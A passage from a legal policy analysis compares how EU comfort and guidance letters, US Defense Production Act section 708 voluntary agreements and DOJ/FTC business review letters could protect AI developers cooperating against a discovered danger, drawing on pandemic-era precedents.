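A hospital might sue the producers for the extra cost if its usual antibiotic supplier switched its factory to sedatives under the joint plan, forcing the hospital to buy the antibiotic elsewhere at twice the price. The producers would show the court the letter but would still have to defend the agreement under Article 101. The letter would probably help them argue that the cooperation was indispensable, since the Commission had considered that point. It would help little if the hospital could prove that the producers had also discussed prices.

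The Commission issued the letter about as quickly as Australia granted most of its interim authorisations, but the letter gave much weaker protection. Australian-style immunity would have defeated the hospital's claim.

### The vaccine event and the shortage of letters

The European Commission's *Antitrust rules and coronavirus* names only one other comfort letter issued under the framework. (Farming has separate crisis rules in EU law.) This second letter concerned an online event on 29 and 31 March 2021, where companies could look for partners to help produce COVID-19 vaccines. Ecorys and SPI, which organised the event on the Commission's behalf, discussed it with the competition department from 19 March and received the European Commission's *Comfort letter* (2021) on 25 March.

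More than 300 companies had expressed interest. Most operated at different levels of the supply chain, so a vaccine developer might meet a supplier of raw materials, but some were direct competitors. Companies could book private 20-minute meetings that neither the organisers nor other companies could join.

Since nobody could monitor these conversations, the Commission set rules for what competitors could discuss. They could not share confidential information about competing products, including prices, costs, customers and expansion plans, and they had to record the topics they covered. Competitors who thought such an exchange was indispensable had to contact the Commission at least 24 hours beforehand. The organisers had to keep a record of which companies met.

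The Commission cleared the meetings but not any later cooperation between the competitors, who could ask for further guidance on it. A similar letter could still help firms that are afraid to talk at all, as the head of the Frontier Model Forum said its members were about distillation. It would let them find out whether they needed an agreement before they asked for permission to make one.

Later in 2021 the Commission announced a similar event for COVID-19 treatments. Its announcement referred to the March letter (European Commission, 2021), and its general account of the period mentions no separate letter for the second event. The organisers may have been able to reuse the earlier conditions.

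The Commission issued only two comfort letters in two and a half years, whereas the ACCC received 33 applications. Morgan Lewis reported in 2020 that the Commission had received numerous other requests for advice, about joint research, data gathering, supply coordination and cooperation between industries.

Oral advice and the framework probably met much of the demand for comfort letters. A firm whose plan matched one of the framework's safe examples did not need a letter. A firm that had already spoken to officials would have gained little more from one, because neither oral advice nor a letter could prevent a private lawsuit. Australian firms had a much stronger reason to apply formally, since only authorisation would give them immunity. Oral advice leaves no public record, so outsiders cannot tell how many plans officials discouraged, or how many firms gave up because they could not get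 anything in writing.

Both letters went to projects that the Commission wanted. It had called on the drug makers to cooperate, and it hosted the vaccine event. The Australian banks and supermarkets, by contrast, could apply for permission whether or not the government had asked them to cooperate. If the Commission's practice in the pandemic is a guide, AI developers who discovered a danger would do well to have another Commission department ask them to cooperate before they approached its competition officials.

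### The informal guidance notice of 2022

The Commission withdrew the framework on 3 October 2022, having concluded that the exceptional circumstances were over. On the same day it adopted the *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022), a revised version of its 2004 notice. Firms were to seek guidance under this notice if the pandemic suddenly worsened and supplies failed again. In *European Commission changes its policy on providing guidance*, the law firm Noerr connects the revision to the pandemic, which seems to have persuaded the Commission that businesses needed advice in more situations than it had expected.

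Firms must meet two conditions to be considered for a guidance letter. Their plan must raise a question that existing case law, guidelines and earlier letters do not answer clearly, and a public answer must be worth giving. To judge whether it is, the Commission considers the economic importance of the product, the EU's policy priorities, the size of the investment and how common such agreements may become. It will not answer hypothetical questions, so firms must be at an advanced stage of planning.

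Applicants can first discuss their request with officials in confidence. They must then submit full information about the plan, their own assessment of the legal question, and a declaration that, as far as they know, the plan is not already before a national court or competition authority. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The revised informal guidance regime brings little to the table if any* (2022) objects that meeting all these conditions only allows firms to apply; the Commission may still decline to give them a letter.

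The novelty condition is poorly suited to emergencies. If sedatives ran short again, producers who wanted to repeat the cooperation of 2020 would be asking a question the Commission had already answered. Officials could apply the condition generously or issue a new temporary framework, but firms could not count on either. A joint delay of an AI model would easily count as novel, but the Commission might say it was not allowed.

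The notice also has no urgent procedure. The Commission undertakes only to use its "best efforts" to tell applicants within a reasonable time what it intends to do. Applying is risky because the Commission keeps the information and can use it to open proceedings, even if the firms withdraw their request.

The Commission publishes its guidance letters after agreeing with the applicants on a public version that protects their business secrets. The notice does not separately cover information that would be dangerous to publish. AI developers who wanted to keep a model's dangerous capability out of the public version would have to argue that it was a business secret, which may often be true, even though their reason for withholding it is the danger.

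The notice is clearer on fines than the 2020 letter. In principle, the Commission will not fine applicants for anything they did in good faith relying on a guidance letter. Applicants lose this protection if they gave materially inaccurate information or the facts have materially changed. The Commission can also re-examine the agreement and modify or revoke the letter. National authorities and courts may take account of a guidance letter as they see fit, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can decide the question differently. A guidance letter creates no rights for the applicants, so they cannot use it to block a claim for damages.

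The Commission issued its first two guidance letters on 9 July 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector*. One went to APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk group, which wanted to work with other operators to buy electric container-handling equipment and set minimum technical specifications for it. The other concerned car makers who wanted to negotiate jointly for licences to patents needed to follow certain technical standards.

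Both groups made their requests in December 2024 and waited about seven months, according to Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement*. The law firm considers this fairly quick, and it may well be for port operators replacing diesel machines over several years, but the drug makers of 2020 could not have waited that long. The Commission did not publish the text of the ports letter until 3 September, according to MLex's *Port operators see EU publish text of guidance on joint purchasing plan* (2025).

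The car makers' case also shows that the Commission's letters do not bind national authorities, and that national reviews do not bind the Commission. Germany's competition authority reviewed the group in June 2024 and had no serious concerns, even though the members' share of demand exceeded 15 per cent in some cases, reasoning that licence fees usually make up less than 1 per cent of the cost of producing a vehicle. Freshfields reports that the Commission made a 15 per cent limit a condition of its letter. The group has to respect the stricter terms to be covered by both.

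Firms have been slow to use the revised notice. The Commission had hoped for requests about cooperation on sustainability, but for almost three years firms seem to have submitted none, according to the law firm De Brauw (2025). In July 2025 the Commission began revising Regulation 1/2003. Its *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026) lists faster investigations and better coordination with national authorities among the aims. Faster investigations would not by themselves bring faster clearance for firms that want to cooperate.

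The Commission seems increasingly willing to consider public goals when it assesses cooperation. It supported the ports agreement partly because electric equipment would reduce emissions. It also intends to count defence readiness among the benefits of joint defence-industry projects, according to Mondaq's *The EU's Defense Readiness Roadmap and Omnibus*. AI developers could argue that safety deserves similar treatment, and that argument would have better prospects before the Commission than in an American court bound by the engineers' case. But the letters of 2020, 2021 and 2025 all concerned firms that wanted to produce more, find partners or buy together, and none approved an agreement among rivals to withhold a product.

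## Voluntary agreements under the US Defense Production Act

In the United States, competitors who cooperate in an emergency can get much stronger protection than a European comfort letter gives, but only the government can start the process. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, a federal official can sponsor a voluntary agreement among rival firms. Firms that keep to its terms then have a defence against antitrust claims by federal prosecutors, state governments and private plaintiffs. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the government took 97 days from its first public notice to finish an agreement, and nearly four more months to publish the first plan for what firms could do together.

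### From immunity to a defence

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, when President Truman asked for economic powers to support the Korean War, and modeled it on the War Powers Acts of the Second World War. The original section 708 gave firms immunity for any "act or omission" that the President requested under a voluntary agreement. Toto, Sigillito and Gidley (2020) call this immunity sweeping in *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements*, a client alert from the law firm White & Case. The government approved 30 agreements within a year, including some with manufacturers of tanks, artillery shells and army trucks.

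Immunity this broad creates a risk that rivals who meet to discuss supply will also discuss prices. Because a voluntary agreement gives them a lawful reason to meet, a meeting followed by matching price rises is weaker evidence of price fixing than it would be in an ordinary cartel case.

In 1975 Congress replaced the immunity with an affirmative defence that required firms to prove they had acted in good faith. According to a Senate report on the change, Congress should grant immunity only in language that "limits and narrows" it. By 1991 Congress had decided that the good-faith requirement was vague and unreasonably hard to meet, and had removed it. A plaintiff can still defeat the defence by showing that a firm acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws".

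### How an agreement comes into force

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the federal disaster agency, coordinates the use of section 708. Its rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *44 C.F.R. Part 332* (1981), fill in the steps that the Act requires:

1. The President finds that conditions may directly threaten the national defence or the programmes that prepare for it. The President can delegate this power to an official whose appointment the Senate has confirmed.
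2. An official who wants to sponsor an agreement writes a proposal, which covers its purpose, the facts behind the finding and the firms that should take part. The Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, consults the chair of the FTC and decides whether the sponsor may go ahead.
3. The sponsor announces and chairs one or more meetings to develop the agreement. Officials from the Justice Department and the FTC must attend. Anyone interested may come, unless the sponsor has grounds to restrict attendance, and the sponsor keeps a verbatim transcript.
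4. The sponsor approves the agreement and certifies in writing that it is necessary for the national defence.
5. The Attorney General consults the FTC chair again. For the agreement to proceed, the Attorney General must find that the government could not reasonably achieve its purpose through a less anticompetitive agreement, or without one.
6. The Justice Department publishes this finding in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the agreement can take effect.

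The sponsor then adds one or more plans of action, which specify what firms may do together. Each plan needs its own finding from the Attorney General.

The Act defines national defence broadly, which makes the President's finding easier to make. The definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The definition does not mention public health, yet FEMA treated the pandemic as a direct threat to the national defence. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to none in April 2026 would add public health emergencies to the definition.

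The Attorney General considers only whether the government could reach the same goal with less damage to competition, whereas Australia's ACCC considers whether the public benefit outweighs the harm. If FEMA could find enough surgical gloves by telephoning each manufacturer separately, the manufacturers would not need to meet, and the Attorney General should refuse to make the finding even if hospitals badly needed gloves. The European requirement that every restriction be indispensable is similar.

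Another advantage of this procedure is that the sponsor can be an agency that understands the emergency, while the Justice Department and the FTC judge the effect on competition. In Australia, the competition authority has to judge both the emergency and the effect on competition, and in March 2020 it often had to do so within a day or two, relying on the applicants' own evidence.

The disadvantage for American companies is that they must persuade a federal official to adopt their plan, and that official must then persuade the Attorney General before the first formal meeting. Australian banks and supermarkets, by contrast, could bring their own plans to the ACCC.

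Supervision continues once an agreement is in force. The sponsor must call or approve every meeting of the participants, send the agenda to the Justice Department and the FTC beforehand, and make sure a federal employee attends. However, a single firm may meet the sponsor alone to hand over information, provided the two antitrust agencies promptly get a copy. Firms must keep their records, including their communications with one another, for five years and show them to officials on request. Either the sponsor or the Attorney General can change or end the agreement after consulting the other and the FTC chair. Otherwise it expires after five years, unless the government repeats the certification and finding to extend it.

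The sponsor can close a meeting or withhold a record only if the information is classified, if another statute exempts it from disclosure, or if it is a trade secret or confidential business information. Classification could keep a dangerous technical finding out of the public transcript. The European notice of 2022 has no comparable rule.

### What firms must prove, and to whom

The protection has been only a defence since 1975, although officials sometimes call it immunity, as they do in the Department of Energy's *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025). A firm that uses the defence must show that it took the disputed action to develop or carry out a government-initiated agreement, followed section 708 and the rules made under it, and kept to the agreement's terms.

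For example, a plan of action might direct three glove manufacturers to supply hospitals in the worst-hit states first. If one of them then cancelled an order from a chain of nursing homes, the chain could sue all three for dividing up customers, which is ordinarily illegal per se. The manufacturers would show the court the plan, FEMA's directions and the minutes of their meetings. If their conduct matched these records, the claim would fail, however much the chain had lost.

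The result would be different if the manufacturers' sales managers had telephoned one another between meetings to agree which customers to drop, because that agreement would fall outside the plan. The court could award the chain three times its loss, and any one of the three manufacturers could have to pay the whole sum because antitrust defendants are jointly liable.

A firm could also lose the defence through a minor mistake. It has to prove that it complied with the rules, so if one meeting took place without a federal employee in the room, it could lose the defence for whatever the participants decided there. Firms therefore have a strong interest in letting the sponsor run the meetings according to the rules.

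The section 708 defence covers the talks that produce an agreement as well as the agreement itself, but it applies only to agreements that the government initiates. Competitors who talk to one another early in a crisis, before any official has proposed an agreement, are not protected, and a later finding cannot protect them. Australia's new law, by contrast, lets the ACCC authorise some past conduct.

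The wording of the defence does not exclude any type of competitor agreement, so in principle it could protect market sharing or an output restraint, which the National Cooperative Research and Production Act does not protect. The sponsor would still have to explain how supplying less helped the national defence. FEMA's rules describe the purpose of voluntary agreements as developing preparedness programmes and "expanding productive capacity and supply", and the pandemic, uranium and munitions projects since 2020 have all aimed to increase supply.

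Lawyers disagree about whether the defence stops every kind of private claim. It applies to federal antitrust law and "any similar law of any State", but class-action lawyers often add claims under state consumer protection laws or for unjust enrichment. Toto and colleagues concede that these claims arguably fall outside the defence, but think courts should treat them as antitrust claims under another name. Otherwise, they argue, plaintiffs could defeat the statute's emergency purpose by relabelling their complaints. They cite litigation over the drug Aggrenox, in which a judge criticised plaintiffs for piecing together state-law claims to get around a Supreme Court precedent.

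The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) finds difficulties with this reading. Section 708's own definition of the antitrust laws leaves out the law on unfair or deceptive practices, which is roughly what state consumer protection laws cover. The report also cites litigation over generic drug prices, in which a district court allowed consumer protection claims to proceed alongside antitrust claims about the same alleged price-fixing. The report suggests that Congress could amend the section if it wants to extend the defence.

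The Research Service's reading fits the statute's text better. Toto and colleagues rely mainly on the statute's purpose, and they urge the Justice Department to support their reading in court, which firms would not need if the wording were clear. The gap may matter less in practice, because a firm that did exactly what a published government plan described would have a good answer to a claim of deception. It would still have to defend itself in court, perhaps in several states at once.

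If the government ends an agreement, firms lose the defence for anything they do afterwards but keep it for what they have already done. If the government narrows an agreement, firms immediately lose protection for anything outside the new terms. The defence does not apply under foreign law, so the European Commission could still take action against American manufacturers that divided up European customers under a FEMA plan.

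### The pandemic agreement of 2020

President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March 2020. Two weeks later he delegated his section 708 powers for the pandemic to the Departments of Health and Human Services and Homeland Security, and on 1 April Homeland Security delegated its share to FEMA. Toto and colleagues, writing that month, thought the agencies were ready to move quickly. The Justice Department and the FTC had just promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days, under a separate letter procedure.

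FEMA announced its plans in the Federal Register (2020) on 12 May, after the Attorney General had approved its request to consult the industry. It proposed a five-year agreement with the main manufacturers, suppliers and distributors of medical goods, for use in this and later pandemics. FEMA held the public meeting by telephone and internet on 21 May, and allotted 90 minutes to it and three minutes to each speaker. It asked for advice on which firms to include and what they should do.

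FEMA published the agreement on 17 August. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) gives the main dates in the 97-day period, and the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020) gives the date of the Attorney General's finding.

| Period in 2020 | Days | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May to 21 May | 9 | FEMA gave notice of the open meeting and released a draft |
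| 21 May to 5 June | 15 | The public sent comments after the meeting |
| 5 June to 31 July | 56 | FEMA considered 34 comments and settled the text; the Justice Department reviewed it and the Attorney General signed the finding |
| 31 July to 17 August | 17 | FEMA and the Justice Department prepared their notices for publication |

The law required an open meeting, a certification, a finding and publication, but it did not require officials to spend 73 days on the last three. The first 24 days come closer to a legal minimum, because people need notice of a meeting and a chance to respond. Even so, FEMA had planned to close comments three business days after the last meeting, but extended the period when commenters asked for more time. Most of the delay therefore came from drafting and review. If the sponsor had had a text ready and the Attorney General had read it at once, they could have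 finished within weeks without breaking any rule. The firms could not have made them move faster, however, because the Attorney General has no deadline for either decision.

During those weeks, industry comments persuaded FEMA to divide the agreement into two parts, according to Georgia Bio's *FEMA pitches voluntary DPA pact to bolster medical supply chain during pandemic*. The first was a general agreement with a committee that all participants joined. The second was a series of plans of action for particular products, each with its own sub-committee. A ventilator maker would therefore not have to attend, or learn from, a discussion of rivals' glove production.

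The division also meant that firms could not coordinate their supplies under the August agreement until a plan was published and they had signed it. FEMA (2020) published the first plan, for masks, gowns and other protective equipment, on 8 December. This was 210 days after the first notice, almost nine months after the President declared the emergency, and exactly eight months after the European drug makers received their comfort letter.

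Four more plans followed on 28 May 2021, covering diagnostic tests, drugs, medical devices and medical gases (Federal Register, 2021). FEMA's *Plan of Action To Establish a National Strategy* (2022) added one for the transport of medical supplies in February 2022. The general agreement was supposed to make later steps quicker, but even with it in place the first plan took 113 days, longer than the agreement itself had taken. FEMA may not have wanted all of the plans sooner, since needs changed during the pandemic.

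Staffing may explain the slowness. According to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA acknowledged that it may have had too few trained staff to manage its use of the Defense Production Act during the pandemic, and that this may have confused other agencies. Some members of Congress also doubted that FEMA was equipped for the job. The ACCC, by comparison, put other work aside and moved its own specialists onto the applications.

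FEMA tightly controlled what the firms did. They could join only at FEMA's invitation, although they could ask for one. They paid their own expenses and could leave with 15 days' written notice. FEMA made the final decisions about who should get scarce goods, and under the testing plan it could divide up supplies only in what it called exigent circumstances. That plan had six sub-committees, including one for nasal and throat swabs and another for pipette tips and the fluid that carries samples. Such narrow groups limit what competitors learn about one another, but they require officials to attend more meetings.

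FEMA handled information much as the European Commission had. Firms would normally send their figures to FEMA, which would combine them and remove the names before passing them on. If competitors had to exchange sensitive figures directly, FEMA would supervise them closely. At the end of a plan, it would ask each firm to delete what it had received, except records it was legally required to keep. Justice Department and FTC officials could attend any meeting, review any proposed action and warn participants if they were about to go beyond their protection, so a firm in doubt could get an answer during the meeting rather than later from a court.

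The agreement required FEMA to announce open meetings in advance but allowed it to announce closed ones up to ten days afterwards. On 8 October 2021, for example, FEMA (2021) published a notice of two half-hour meetings held on 30 September and 7 October. A firm that FEMA had not invited could therefore learn of a meeting between its competitors too late to object to what they planned to discuss.

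### Section 708 since the pandemic

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Congress had extended it to 30 September 2026. Section 708 is one of four provisions that the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists as exempt from expiry, so it stays in force when the rest of the Act lapses, as happened in October and November 2025. The Act's definition of national defence is not among the four. During a lapse, a plaintiff might argue that section 708 covers less than it did while the broad definition applied.

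The pandemic agreement was due to expire on 17 August 2025 unless the Attorney General approved an extension. Without one, FEMA would have to start again from the first step if a new pandemic occurred.

Other agreements have lasted much longer. Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon had two standing arrangements of this kind. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet lets the government call on commercial airlines, and the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, which dates from 1997, does the same for American merchant ships. Shipowners who join get priority for military cargoes in peacetime. Section 708 works best when the government settles the terms long before it needs the transport, as it did with these arrangements. If FEMA had written its pandemic agreement and a plan for protective equipment in 2019, the 210 days would have passed before the pandemic began.

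An executive order published on 29 May 2025 directed the Energy Department to seek voluntary agreements with American nuclear companies so that they could buy enriched uranium together. The United States depends heavily on foreign suppliers for this fuel, and the department hoped that a consortium would help rebuild domestic production. Before making an agreement, the department had to issue its own rules for section 708, as every sponsoring department must. FEMA avoided this delay in 2020 because it already had rules, issued in 1981.

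The Department of Energy published its rules on 25 August. It found the circumstances urgent enough to skip prior public comment, but section 708 still prevented the rules from taking effect for 30 days. Unlike most of FEMA's 97 days, this wait is a legal minimum that a declaration of urgency cannot waive. Any department that has never sponsored a voluntary agreement would face the same wait before it could use its own rules. The Department of Energy then announced a public meeting in Washington to develop the consortium's agreement.

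The Pentagon has also turned to section 708 to increase the supply of weapons. On 11 June 2026 the President found that limited production capacity and fragile supply chains for munitions might threaten the national defence. He delegated to the Secretary of War, as the defence secretary is now known, the power to make voluntary agreements. The Federal Register (2026) published the finding six days later. Rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems are among the parts in shortest supply, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

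Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial base policy, told an audience in Washington that it had taken "nine months to make this work". He wanted competing suppliers to discuss shortages with the government and one another, and "essentially collude, for want of a better term". He also hoped to include other industries, such as tyre makers. Only the first step was complete by then, and the President's order still required the Secretary to get the Attorney General's approval before formally consulting the companies.

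A delay of this length is tolerable for uranium and rocket motors, which have been scarce for years and will take years more to produce in quantity. In both cases the government is using an emergency power to address a slow industrial decline. Firms that discover a danger and need to act together within days could use section 708 only if a sponsor had already put an agreement in place, with a plan of action broad enough to cover that danger.

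## Expedited review letters from the US antitrust agencies

Five large medical distributors requested a letter from the Justice Department on 30 March 2020 and received it on 4 April. With that letter, they were cooperating to supply masks and gowns eight months before FEMA published its plan of action for those products. Firms can get such a letter much faster than they can get the protection of section 708, but it protects them much less in court.

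### The ordinary procedure

Before carrying out a plan, American firms can describe it to either antitrust agency and ask whether the agency would challenge it. The Justice Department answers with a business review letter, and the FTC with an advisory opinion, usually from its staff.

The Justice Department's procedure began with "railroad releases", in which it agreed not to start criminal proceedings. The current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Antitrust Division business review procedure* (2010), cover only proposed conduct. Applicants must supply all relevant background, complete copies of their agreements and a detailed account of any oral understandings. The Department can demand more information, make its own inquiries or refuse to consider the request. Firms can rely only on a signed letter because the Department's officials cannot give clearance orally, which European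 Commission officials often did in 2020.

A letter covers only the firms that requested it. If three AI developers obtained one for sharing safety tests, a fourth that wanted to take part a month later would have to request its own. The Commission's letter to the drug makers, by contrast, let any manufacturer join.

The Department publishes the request and its reply as soon as it replies, and the supporting documents within 30 days. Applicants can ask it to withhold material, but they must identify the passages, state the shortest delay they need and show good cause. The rule's examples of good cause all concern harm to the applicant's business. However, the rule also allows limits on disclosure based on statutes, executive orders or "the national interest". AI developers would therefore have a better argument for withholding a dangerous finding than they have under the European notice. Firms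 can withdraw a request at any time, but the Department can keep their documents and use them for any governmental purpose.

The two agencies have said that they generally take several months to answer once they have all the information. Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026), a law firm analysis, puts the Justice Department's usual time at three to six months. The letters can approve quite far-reaching cooperation. In 2013 the Department said it had "no present intention" of challenging a joint venture that would become the only provider of flight support services at a Connecticut airport. Even so, the Department received fewer than five requests a year from 2009 to 2019.

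### The seven-day target of 2020

The Justice Department and FTC promised faster answers in their *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19* on 24 March 2020, 11 days after the President declared a national emergency. They would aim to resolve requests about public health and safety within seven calendar days of receiving all necessary information. The agencies decide when the information is complete. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2020) warned that they often ask more questions, so firms were unlikely to have an answer within a week of first contacting them.

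The agencies could move this quickly because they needed no new law. They had also done something similar before. An older Justice Department guide for applicants, *Introduction to Antitrust Division Business Reviews*, lists an "Expedited Procedure for Hurricane Business Reviews".

Applicants to the Justice Department had to explain how their plan related to COVID-19, who would take part, which products and places it covered and how long it would last. They also had to attach any contracts, name their main expected customers and describe the importance of competing suppliers. They sent this by email, and the Department could take any further information orally. The FTC kept its usual requirements and also required applicants to explain how their plan related to the pandemic.

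An answer from either agency lasted one year, and firms that needed longer could renew it through the same quick procedure. The one-year limit is a sensible safeguard, since officials who have only a week to examine a plan should have to look at it again.

The Justice Department issued six expedited letters and completed every review within the seven-day target, according to its *Spotlight on Response to COVID-19*. One letter went to the National Pork Producers Council, whose members wanted to exchange information about killing hogs they could not sell. Another went to four companies that wanted common quality standards for collecting plasma from recovered patients. The drug wholesaler AmerisourceBergen and an association of hair braiders also received letters. Six is a small number for the size of the US economy, but US firms, like European ones, could not gain immunity by applying.

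The letters to the distributors and to a group of antibody makers illustrate two different kinds of cooperation.

| | Medical distributors | Antibody makers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | McKesson, Owens & Minor, Cardinal Health, Medline, Henry Schein | Eli Lilly, AbCellera, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech, GSK |
| Date asked | 30 March 2020 | 15 July 2020 |
| Date answered | 4 April 2020 | 23 July 2020 |
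| Wait | 5 days | 8 days |
| Conduct cleared | Working with federal agencies to find, import and distribute protective equipment and medicines | Exchanging technical information about factories, processes and raw materials |
| Main limits | No use of the cooperation to raise prices or reduce output or quality | No exchange of prices, commercial terms or research plans |
| Duration of letter | One year | One year |

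The antibody makers waited one day longer than the target, counting from the date of their request. The Department presumably started counting later, when it had everything it needed.

### The distributors and the antibody makers

The distributors were working with FEMA and the health department to relieve shortages. They would help the government find new suppliers, clear bottlenecks abroad and send goods to the hotspots FEMA had designated. One project, Airbridge, brought in medical supplies from other countries on flights organised by the government.

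The distributors had already started some of this work. The Department does not usually review ongoing conduct, but Delrahim (2020), then head of its Antitrust Division, made an exception because of the emergency. Firms that start work before requesting a review cannot count on such an exception, and they remain exposed to liability for anything they did before the letter arrived.

Most of the cooperation took place at the government's direction and in its presence, but the distributors said they would sometimes need to communicate without an official on the call or in the email chain. They therefore promised not to use the cooperation to raise prices, reduce output or profiteer. If an agency asked for competitively sensitive information, each company would make all reasonable efforts to give it to that agency alone. When the disruption ended, they would dissolve the arrangement and notify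 the Department in writing.

The Department could answer in five days partly because its lawyers regularly attended the meetings. Delrahim relied on the companies' account of the facts but could check it against what the lawyers had seen. Firms whose plan was new to the government would have had to explain it from the beginning.

His legal reasoning also depended on the government's role. Antitrust law does not apply to federal agencies, and courts have extended this immunity to private firms when an agreement with a federal agency, or a clearly defined federal policy, compels their cooperation and a federal agency supervises it. Delrahim concluded that shipments directed by FEMA under its agreements with the distributors met both conditions.

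The antibody makers could not use this argument because their plan involved no direct collaboration with the government (World Law Group, 2020). They were separately developing antibody treatments for COVID-19 and did not know which would work. By one estimate, the United States would need at least 25 million doses, almost half of all antibody doses sold there in 2019. No single company could produce that many, and adapting a factory to a new antibody can take several months. The companies wanted to compare their facilities in advance to expand production quickly once regulators approved a treatment.

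In his reply, Delrahim (2020) applied the rule of reason and found that the exchange would probably increase the supply of treatments and was unlikely to lead to collusion. The companies could share technical details of their factories, manufacturing processes and available raw materials. They could also reveal how much capacity they would consider setting aside for COVID-19 antibodies, but not their capacity for other drugs. This limit protected competition between those that sold rival treatments for asthma and cancer.

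AI developers who wanted to share methods for testing dangerous capabilities could cite the antibody letter as a precedent, since it approved an exchange of technical information among rivals without government direction. Staying within its limits would be harder, because the antibody makers had agreed not to share their research plans, and a company that warns competitors about what an unreleased model can do reveals something about its own plans. Neither letter would support a joint delay. The distributors had promised not to reduce output, and the antibody makers won approval because they were likely to increase it.

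The distributors' letter worried some observers. Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Clears Big U.S. PPE Distributors to Cooperate* (2020) questioned whether firms in concentrated markets would find it easier to coordinate after the crisis, since their employees would have formed close relationships. The distributors had agreed to work with the Department on sequestering sensitive documents, but employees would still remember what they had learned.

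### What a letter is worth in court

A business review letter protects firms best against the Justice Department itself. According to the federal rules, the Department has never brought a criminal case after stating that it did not intend to sue, if the applicants had made a full and true disclosure. That record is valuable to executives who might otherwise risk prison, but it exists partly because firms planning an obvious cartel do not apply.

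The Justice Department can later withdraw a letter, as it did in August 2026 with a 1987 letter to Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote their shares. The firm had said it would not advise on companies' operations, but the Department found it was doing so through a consulting business. The letter had never covered that work, so the firm could not have relied on it for the consulting even before the withdrawal. AI developers would face this problem much sooner, because a letter describing their tests and models could be out of date within months.

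A letter does not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. If the Justice Department had approved a joint slowdown by AI companies, their subscribers could still have filed the class action of September 2026. Robinson Bradshaw's *COVID-19 Legal Update* nevertheless says that letters and advisory opinions can provide helpful evidence in such a case. Toto and colleagues go further, reporting that federal judges have dismissed civil cases when the joint activity fell within a business review. They name no cases, so it is hard to tell whether the letters led to the dismissals or the conduct was lawful anyway. They also have an interest in the matter, since Delrahim's letter to the pork producers a month later was addressed to Toto.

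Suppose a chain of dental clinics had ordered gowns from Henry Schein, and the company sent them to a hospital in one of FEMA's hotspots instead. If the chain sued the five distributors for dividing up customers, the distributors could claim the immunity that courts give to supervised cooperation with a federal agency. The letter would help by documenting FEMA's role, but the judge would have to decide independently whether the immunity applied.

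If the distributors had agreed among themselves to stop supplying dentists, without direction from FEMA, the letter could help the dentists instead. It records the distributors' promise not to use their cooperation to reduce output, and the chain's lawyers could quote that promise to show that the companies knew the limits. A letter therefore lowers the risk for firms that do exactly what they described, and gives them a strong reason to do nothing else. One member of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel of antitrust experts likewise thought letters on AI safety could be useful for "giving comfort and setting limits".

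### The withdrawn guidelines and the inquiry of 2026

Firms can sometimes do without a letter if the agencies have published clear general guidance. From 2000 to 2024, they could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, in which the two agencies explained how they assessed joint ventures, joint research and exchanges of information. The guidelines also included "safety zones" for certain kinds of cooperation (law firm Wiley, *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, 2026). During the 2020 emergency, the agencies referred firms to the guidelines, and Delrahim cited them repeatedly when he approved the antibody makers' plan.

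The agencies withdrew their guidelines on competitor collaboration in December 2024, saying that the guidelines were no longer reliable and did not address new technologies such as AI. They did not issue a replacement. The Justice Department's business review programme had also been inactive since 2021, so AI companies that were unsure of their legal position had neither general guidance on collaboration nor a working procedure for requesting a letter from the department.

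On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into possible new guidance. They later moved the deadline for comments from 24 April to 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance on Business* (2026). Several organisations used the inquiry to ask for guidance on AI. The Just Security article lists RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, scholars at two other research institutes, and the Law Reform Institute, through which the article's authors work.

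The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked for a safe harbour (conduct the agencies promise not to challenge) for cooperation on both AI safety and AI security. It would cover cooperation on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and on faults that arise without an attacker, such as hallucinations. The institute also wanted the agencies to update their 2014 statement on cyber threats. That statement deals with technical details such as attackers' internet addresses, whereas AI developers may need to tell one another about weaknesses in their models.

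These proposals would probably not protect a joint delay. The institute endorses limits suggested by Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, who would exclude "naked" agreements on output, meaning those that serve no wider legitimate collaboration. AI developers could argue that a delay was part of a joint safety programme, but they would be relying on the agencies to accept that argument and on private plaintiffs not to challenge it.

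The Justice Department revived its review letters before the agencies had finished their inquiry. On 8 July 2026 Dina Kallay, a senior official in the Antitrust Division, gave companies an "open invitation" to submit requests. Morrison Foerster doubts that answers will come quickly and thinks they may take longer than the old three to six months, because the division is short of staff. The seven-day procedure would not help AI developers, since the agencies created it solely for the pandemic. They could just as easily announce a similar one for AI, but they would need people who could assess both the claimed danger and the effect on competition within a week.

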